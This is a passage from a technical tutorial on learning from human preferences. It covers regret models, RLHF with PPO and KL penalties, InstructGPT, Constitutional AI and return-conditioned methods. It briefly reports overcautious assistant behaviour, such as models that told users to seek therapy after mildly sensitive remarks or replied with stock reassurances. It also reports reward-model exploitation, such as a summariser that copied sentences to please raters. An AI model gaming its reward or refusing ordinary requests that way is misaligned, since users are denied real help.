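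regret(clip) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* and Q* are the values under the best policy, so each term is the expected return lost by taking an action. A clip with only optimal actions has zero regret. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses regret in place of reward, and the clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

In one of their examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has not yet lost any reward. But the second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

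The two models' predictions also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal chance. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If a win gives 9 instead of 11, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. The table shows how often each model predicts that people prefer one clip to another.

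| Clips compared | Partial return, win of 11 or 9 | Regret, win of 11 | Regret, win of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and lucky over safe | More than 99.9% | 62% | 38% |
| Risky and unlucky over safe | Less than 0.1% | 62% | 38% |
| Lucky over unlucky | More than 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

People who judge clips by partial return almost always prefer a win to the safe clip and the safe clip to a loss, so their answers hardly change when the gamble goes from good to bad. The change shows only in how often they mistakenly prefer the safe clip to a win: about once in 60,000 answers for a win of 11, and about once in 8,000 for a win of 9. If people judge by regret instead, the majority switches from the risky action to the safe one when the gamble turns bad, whatever the outcome in the clip. A similar problem affects policies trained on lucky trajectories.

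Partial return can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If every clip has the same length, adding 2 points to each step raises every clip's score equally and changes none of the predicted answers. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing comparisons between clips of different lengths. Knox and colleagues proved that if people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips always identify the set of optimal policies.

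Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how people judge clips. The workers learned to drive a van across a grid, where the van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs for each move. They then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The table gives each model's average loss on preferences it had not been fitted to, where lower is better.

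| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, though neither model was very accurate. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip whose van ended in a better position relative to where it started.

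The researchers then learned rewards from the answers and computed the best policy for each reward. With small sets of answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With large sets, both models always produced one. These results understate the difference between the models, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model's policy did worse than random driving.

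The van always moved as directed, so the study did not test how people judge luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is presented. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea by trying to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of changing the model to fit their answers.

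Using the wrong model can bring back the problem of the broken lift. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. In the lobby, taking the working lift has a regret of 0 and using the front desk has a regret of 2, so people prefer the clip of the lift. The learner concludes that taking the lift is itself worth 2 more than using the front desk, which gives the right policy only while the lift works.

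The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. A language model's two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions, so the choice between the two models matters less for such answers than in robotics.

### When people disagree

Knox and colleagues fitted one reward to the answers of all 50 people, which is common practice. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a slightly higher reward. It would do the same for one person who wavered and chose A 60% of the time. Always giving A makes sense for that person, but in a divided group it gives 40% of people the answer they like less.

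The pooled reward doesn't always follow the majority either. Suppose three raters prefer short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, while two prefer medium to long and long to short. Each rater compares each pair once.

| Answer | Comparisons won, out of 10 | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7 | 1.55 |
| Short | 6 | 1.25 |
| Long | 2 | 0 |

Medium answers get the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer short answers to medium ones. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by total wins, and medium answers get five wins against long ones. If the developer had left long answers out of the data, short answers would have ranked first. The pooled reward therefore depends on which alternatives the raters saw.

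Strong preferences also count for less in the pooled reward than in an average of everyone's rewards. Suppose that, on a common scale, A is worth 4 more than B for 60% of raters and 10 less for the other 40%. On average, A is worth 1.6 less. But the logistic curve is nearly flat at large differences, so the second group's answers barely reflect how much worse A is for them. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, about 59% of all answers favour A, and so does the pooled reward.

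Even one person's goals can conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speed and safety in driving. A rater may be unable to choose between a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one, and may still be unable to choose if the fast route becomes slightly faster. This differs from finding the two routes equally good, since a slight improvement to one would then decide the choice. A single reward cannot represent this inability to choose, because it would have to give the slow route the same value as both versions of the fast one, even though the rater clearly prefers the faster version.

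Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers. Drago and colleagues instead treat "incomparable" as a fourth possible response, alongside a preference for either option and indifference, and learn a separate reward for each objective. They proved that no suitable model with two or more objectives has a convex loss, the bowl-like shape that lets an algorithm reach the best fit by always moving downhill, so these rewards are harder to fit. Having separate rewards also usually means there is no single best policy, and someone has to decide which trade-off between speed and safety the car should follow.

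## 2019 to 2022: human preferences train language models

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token of text, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue a document, but a likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic adapted to language models the comparison-based method that had taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

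### Writing as a decision process

In the decision process for writing, each action appends a token to the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Zeng and colleagues write as

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The policy's own choices are the only source of chance in this process. The parcel robot had to ride the lift many times to learn how often it worked, but a developer knows exactly which state follows each token and can return to any earlier state by pasting the text back in. If the reward model is fixed, the same answer to the same prompt always gets the same score. A user's replies would add chance if the episode included them, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ends each episode after one answer and calls this a bandit environment,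 the usual name for a problem with a single decision.

Single-answer training therefore lacks the random transitions that motivate much of reinforcement learning, but it still has two difficulties. The first is the number of possible answers. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 24-token continuation can take more than 10¹¹² forms.

The other is that the score applies to a finished answer. Supervised learning improves a model by following the slope of a loss, but a sampled answer is a list of discrete tokens. A tiny change in the model's parameters changes the probability of each token and leaves the tokens already drawn as they were, so their score has no slope to follow. Policy gradients avoid this by differentiating the probabilities instead. Expected reward is Σ π(y)r(y), and ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇ ln π(y), so

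∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y)∇π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ ln π(y)]

A developer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers, scoring them, and making each answer more likely in proportion to its score. This works for any reward function that returns a number.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from the rewards makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first. The derivative ∇ ln π is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. With the raw rewards, the update is 0.5 if the model draws the first answer and 0 if it draws the second. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 makes the update 0.25 for both answers.

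### The three stages

The standard procedure, with the numbers from Ouyang and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model learns to copy answers that people wrote to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. The model writes several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and people rank them. A copy of the model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, learns to predict the rankings.
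3. Policy training. The model answers 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the expected score. This stage needs no new human labels.

The first stage matters for the third because a policy gradient can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes gives.

Ranking saves labour because putting nine answers in order gives 36 comparisons. But each answer appears in eight of them, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so they shifted the scores to make the human-written answers average zero.

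### What the KL penalty aims for

In the third stage, the policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. The reference policy is usually the model from the first stage:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the score of each sampled answer. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps answers similar to those the reward model learned from and stops the policy from settling on one kind of answer.

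This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define a new policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective, the reference policy cancels:

J(π) = Σ π(y)[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. This policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by the answer's exponentiated reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

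Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 2. The reward multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(2/β).

| Penalty strength | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| β = 0.5 | 54.6 | 86% |

Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. A model that should write varied stories would write the same story every time. They read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this view, the goal is to approximate a known distribution, and reinforcement learning is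 one of several ways to do it. Another is to sample from the reference policy and filter the results.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. As evidence, they note that training without the penalty degrades the text and that other divergence-minimising methods work about as well. This is a good argument that reinforcement learning is not the only way to reach π*, but π* is still hard to reach because Z is a sum over every possible answer.

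Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, approximated π* by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. This worked for policies close to the reference but took too much computation for those further away. At a divergence of 10, which they used in one of their tasks, a typical answer from the new policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the reference, so random draws from the reference would rarely find one. Reinforcement learning could reach policies further from the reference. But at divergences where they could compare its reward with the optimum, it was still well below after two million practice continuations. More training closed most of the gap.

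### Clipping the updates

Sampling from a large model is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch of answers. But after the first update, the batch comes from an old version of the policy. The algorithm can correct for this by multiplying each action's advantage A by the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one. Maximising ρA without a limit makes the policy change too much. When Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried this on seven simulated robot tasks, the average score was −0.39, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result.

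Their paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which the language-model studies adopted. It maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it. The table shows what this does with ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
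| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The policy gains nothing extra by making a good action more than 20% more likely than before, or a bad action more than 20% less likely. In the last row, the policy has made a bad action more likely, so the full penalty remains. With clipping, the average score on the robot tasks rose to 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty instead. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to TRPO's limit on policy changes that avoids TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations.

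The clipping ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can still drift a long way over many batches. The KL penalty in the training objective discourages this drift because it always compares the policy with the same reference policy.

PPO also needs an advantage for every token, even though the reward comes only at the end. Another network, the value function, estimates the final score from the text so far. Stiennon and colleagues initialized it from the reward model and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because sharing them partly destroyed the policy's pretraining. Training therefore uses four large networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

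### From copied sentences to good summaries

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They needed little feedback for simple matters of style. After the model was trained on 5,000 judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, raters preferred it to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for vivid description.

Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 judgements, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the first three sentences of the post beat its summaries 55% of the time. Copying did help accuracy, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they had wanted the model to summarise rather than copy, and they suspected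 that raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The raters agreed with the researchers on only 46% of the four-way choices, while the researchers agreed with one another on about 60%.

In earlier work, labels arrived continuously during training, which made bad ones hard to catch in time. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

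They trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The trained models also wrote good summaries of news articles, which they had not been trained on. Optimizing more strongly against an early reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

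This is strong evidence that the method can surpass the demonstrations a model starts from. It does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations, because the labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons and the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries to test against. Policy training for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the results with Pythia, a family of open models.

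### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to a wide range of requests. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called them InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's developer service, and about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs.

| 175-billion InstructGPT compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
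|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples of good answers in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

Labellers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The last row is the most relevant to whether reinforcement learning is worth using, because it shows the effect of the second and third stages alone. But those stages also introduced rankings for 33,000 prompts, so the 73% reflects the combined effect of the extra feedback and the algorithm.

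On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the given text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. It also got worse at some tasks the labellers had not been asked to judge, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse these losses and lowered the reward considerably. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the policy updates worked better, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Policy training, including this mixture, used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

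Pairs of labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller. Contractors who had provided none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had not just learned the quirks of its original labellers, but the new contractors came from the same agencies. Ouyang and colleagues stress that they matched the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia working from OpenAI's instructions, rather than to human values in general.

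### New comparisons every week

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training, the Pong agent learned only half of its goal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic worked on the same problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowd workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

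| Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Early model, best of usually 16 answers by reward model score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Each round of RLHF produced better answers. People compared these answers, and the team trained a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far. To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, the team trained two policies on helpfulness datasets of equal size, one from the early model only and one drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the mixture included the best-of-16 answers, the test supports comparing better answers as training goes on, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them.

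The KL penalty hardly mattered here. The team set β to 0.001, and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. With β that small, the optimal policy would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward, so it would almost always give the highest-reward answer. The trained policy was far from that optimum. It stayed close to its starting point because training was limited, and the team suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

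Researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Even so, RLHF improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on standard tests given without examples, while small models got worse. The harmfulness data caused more trouble because workers always picked the worse answer, which showed the model what to avoid but little about how to handle a dangerous request well. Earlier versions of the assistant responded to any mildly sensitive remark by advising the user to seek therapy.

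### Feedback written by AI

Anthropic's next method replaced the human judgements about harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles in plain language, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. The method has two parts:

1. A helpful model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds of this on many prompts, a pretrained model learns to copy the rewritten answers.
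2. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another language model picks the less harmful one according to a random principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons about harm made by an AI and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness made by humans. The AI labels were probabilities, which showed how close each judgment was, and they worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Letting the judging model reason in writing first made it overconfident, so the team had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

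Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and about as helpful. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the human labels came from a period when workers rewarded evasive answers, while the workers who judged the final models were told to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones. Some of the difference may come from this change in instructions. Too much training also had familiar effects, such as an assistant that told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

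Without human labels, developers can change the goal by rewriting a principle and generating new comparisons, and they don't have to hire anyone. Human judgement then goes into choosing the principles, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues admit they did in a fairly ad hoc way.

By 2026, AI models could supply the material for every stage. In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues still present demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard sequence, but they note that a strong model sometimes writes the demonstrations and that another may judge the finished system. In its June 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training material. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on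 crowd workers, which suggests that the company still uses paid human judgement. Anthropic calls its training mix proprietary, so the list doesn't show how much weight human comparisons now have relative to AI-written ones.

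## 2019 onwards: reinforcement learning recast as prediction, and the problem of luck

Training a language model with PPO takes four large networks, and deep reinforcement learning in general is hard to tune. Supervised learning is easier to get working, but it normally needs examples of good behaviour. In 2019 two groups of researchers proposed that an agent could instead learn from its own mediocre attempts, as long as it also learned how good each attempt was.

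### Asking for a return

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that a poor attempt is a perfect example of how to get a poor result. If a robot earned 3 points, its actions show what to do when the aim is 3 points. The policy can therefore train on every attempt, with the return as an extra input, and a developer can later enter a higher number. This is return conditioning. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

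1. Draw a target return and run the policy with that target as an input.
2. Label each step with the return that actually followed it, whatever the target was.
3. Add the labelled steps to the stored data, and train the policy to predict each action from the state and the label.
4. Shift the targets towards the highest returns so far.

The method comes from an objective much like the one in RLHF, and the solution has the same form. It multiplies the probability of each past trajectory by exp(Z/β), where Z is the trajectory's return. Trajectories with the same return get the same factor, so their relative frequencies do not change. Ordinary supervised learning can therefore fit the behaviour for each return, and all the improvement comes from raising the target returns. But the weighting also favours trajectories whose returns were high by luck, as path weighting did in inverse reinforcement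 learning.

A variant that labelled each action with its estimated advantage worked better than one that used the return. Even so, the paper reported a significant gap between its method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, described the same reversal. Standard algorithms predict rewards, while his takes the desired reward as an input and maps it to actions. The input can also include a time limit, which allows commands such as "get a lot of reward within this many steps". According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the idea has had the most success with transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) trained on fixed datasets.

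### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) combines these ideas by writing each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. A small GPT-style model learns to predict each action from the items before it. To use the model, a developer enters a target return and the starting state, then subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 7.

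Much of the Decision Transformer's appeal was that it needs no value estimates or discount factor. Q-learning trains its estimate for one state to match the reward plus its own estimate for the next state, which is known as bootstrapping. Errors can then compound, and an agent with a fixed dataset cannot try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. With the Decision Transformer, the label on the first step already includes any reward at the end of the episode, so that reward doesn't have to be passed back through estimates one step at a time. Developers could also reuse the tools that had made language models easy to scale.

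In one example, Chen and colleagues trained the model on random walks through a small network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. When they asked it for the highest possible return from each point, the model produced shortest paths, even though it had not been trained on expert demonstrations.

They then compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and behavioural cloning. In the table, a score of 100 equals the performance of an expert policy on the robot tasks and of a professional player on the Atari games.

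| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The lead on Breakout is uncertain because the scores varied by almost 100 points across three training runs. Some of the advantage over cloning comes from ignoring bad data. When Chen and colleagues cloned only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the recordings, the best of these versions did about as well as the Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks. They note that this method is impractical because finding the right percentage requires trials in the environment.

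The target return also needs tuning. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) explains that developers usually start with a target above the highest possible return, but that performance suffers if the target is much too high or too low.

### When a good return was luck

The parcel robot described earlier chose between a reliable corridor and an unreliable lift. Only the lift ever produced a return of 9, so a return-conditioned policy given a target of 9 always takes the lift, even though the corridor has a higher average return.

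Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, argued that the standard tests had hidden this problem. Atari games and simulated robots involve almost no chance, so a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. In a conversation or a drive through traffic, the same actions may work once and fail the next time.

Their simplest example is a gambling game with three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The other gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The training data come from a player who picks each action a third of the time. Among the plays that paid 1, the share that came from the first gamble is

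(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

and the other two-thirds came from the safe action. A policy that receives a target of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

The problem is that the selected plays contain all of the gamble's wins and none of its losses. More data would only make the estimates of the same proportions more precise. A larger network wouldn't help either, because predicting the data perfectly still gives −0.17.

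Paster and colleagues proved exactly which goals avoid this. A return-conditioned policy, or one that receives any other kind of goal, can reliably achieve the goal if and only if

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal achieved)

at every step, where the history includes the latest action. In other words, the news that the goal will be met must not help anyone predict what the environment does next. "A return of 1" fails this test, because it raises the chance that the gamble pays from 50% to 100%. "Take the safe action" passes, because it is entirely up to the agent. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole history. An earlier draft claimed it for policies without memory, until another group found a counterexample.

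Their repair, called ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average that luck cannot affect. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It trains against a second network, which tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster label. The first network changes the clusters to make the label useless for this, while keeping the label informative about the agent's actions.
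2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains as before, but with the cluster's average return as its input.

In the gambling game, the clusters should match the three actions, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. Only the safe action gives an average of 1. When nothing is random, each trajectory can have a cluster to itself and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

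The other two tests were games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that 20% of the time it failed to block the right-hand column. Half the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always played in that column. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent scored 1 for building a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise. The table gives each method's best average return, where the maximum is 1.

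| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

On 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them. CQL estimates average outcomes, so it did well on the gambling game, but it did much worse than return conditioning on Connect Four. Whether a game involves chance therefore does not by itself predict which of the two methods will do better. The type of network also matters. When Paster and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler network that was given only the current state, return conditioning dropped to 0.24 on Connect Four, below CQL, while ESPER stayed at 0.99.

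ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) adds that the policy may blend two very different behaviours if they have the same average return. It replaces the return as the policy's input with a learned code for each trajectory that carries no information about random rewards or transitions. It then estimates the average return for each code and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate.

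### Conditions for finding the best policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, asked what it would take for return conditioning to find the best policy. They prove a guarantee under three conditions:

- From every starting state, the target return turns up in the data with probability at least α.
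- Each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², given unlimited data. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the data reach the target (α = 0.01), the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. If outcomes don't depend on chance (ε = 0) and the target is the best possible return, the policy is optimal as long as the data contain that return.

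A little randomness can do a lot of harm if good actions are rare in the data. Suppose action A gives a return of 1 in 99% of cases and action B in 1%, but the data contain B 99 times as often as A. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, since 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01. A policy given a target of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing A would average 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, so no other target helps.

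The need for the target to appear in the data causes problems even when the environment isn't random. In another of their examples, the first move leads to one of two branches. The first branch gives a reward of 1 for an action taken only 10% of the time in the data, and the second gives 0.5 for an action taken half the time. A total of 3 is then about 16 times as likely to have come from the second branch, so a policy conditioned on a total of 3 goes there. Only totals above H/2, where H is the number of steps, lead the policy to the first branch. Finding one takes on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, or ten billion for a 20-step task. Q-learning and other methods based on dynamic programming only require each individual transition to be in the data, because they compute the value of long sequences from those transitions.

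For the same reason, return conditioning generally can't join the good part of one trajectory to the good part of another, a step researchers call stitching. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one set of the parcel robot's recordings starts in the lobby. Half the time the robot takes a working lift upstairs, but it then always goes to the wrong door and earns nothing. In a second set, the robot starts on the stairs, reaches the same floor and always delivers the parcel, for a reward of 1.

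Together, the recordings show that a robot can deliver a parcel from the lobby by taking the lift and then doing what the second robot did. Dynamic programming finds this route because it assigns a value of 1 to the upper floor, and therefore to taking the lift. But every recording that started in the lobby ended with a return of 0, so a target of 1 in the lobby matches nothing in the data. Even with targets chosen by hand for each state, the robot takes the lift only half the time. A Decision Transformer can do worse, because its predictions also depend on the history, and no recorded robot that came from the lobby went to the right door.

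A neural network might still generalise to returns it has never seen. The researchers tested this on a task in which a point had to get around a wall. A simple return-conditioned network combined two kinds of trajectory almost as well as dynamic programming, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added trajectories that led away from the goal, the simple network failed too. It had apparently been taking the most common action in the data until it reached a state where the target return was useful. One of the two dynamic programming methods also struggled with the added trajectories.

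On larger benchmarks, dynamic programming usually did better, most clearly in mazes that required stitching. Return conditioning did better on a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations as data. The demonstrations were good but covered few situations, which made one of the dynamic programming methods highly unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, dynamic programming recovered.

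### Imitating only success

Russo looks at the same family of methods from the other direction. Instead of asking when conditioning finds the best policy, he asks what it does to the policy that produced the data. He starts with rewards that are simply success or failure. Let Q(s, a) be the old policy's chance of eventual success after taking action a in state s, and let V(s) be its chance of success from s overall. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

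π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

If this policy chooses one action and the old policy takes over afterwards, the average chance of success is

Σ π₊(a | s)Q(s, a) = Σ π(a | s)Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q)/V(s)

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q over the old policy's choices. As a fraction of V(s), the gain is Var(Q)/V(s)². Russo calls this quantity the action-influence, because it measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. It can't be negative, and following the new policy for the whole episode gains at least as much as following it for one step. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate, even when outcomes are random.

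The action-influence also equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, Σ (π₊ − π)²/π, which measures how far the policy has moved. Developers can compute this divergence at states along the successful trajectories without running new trials. If it is small, the policy has probably improved very little.

Russo illustrates the weakness of the method with two actions that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy chooses each half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. The success-conditioned policy chooses them with probabilities of exactly 0.495 and 0.505, and its success rate is

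0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

Always choosing the better action would give 0.505, so one round closes only 1% of the gap. Each further round, with fresh data from the latest policy, multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes ln 99 / ln 1.0202, or about 230 rounds. An algorithm that estimated the two success rates from enough data could switch to the better action at once.

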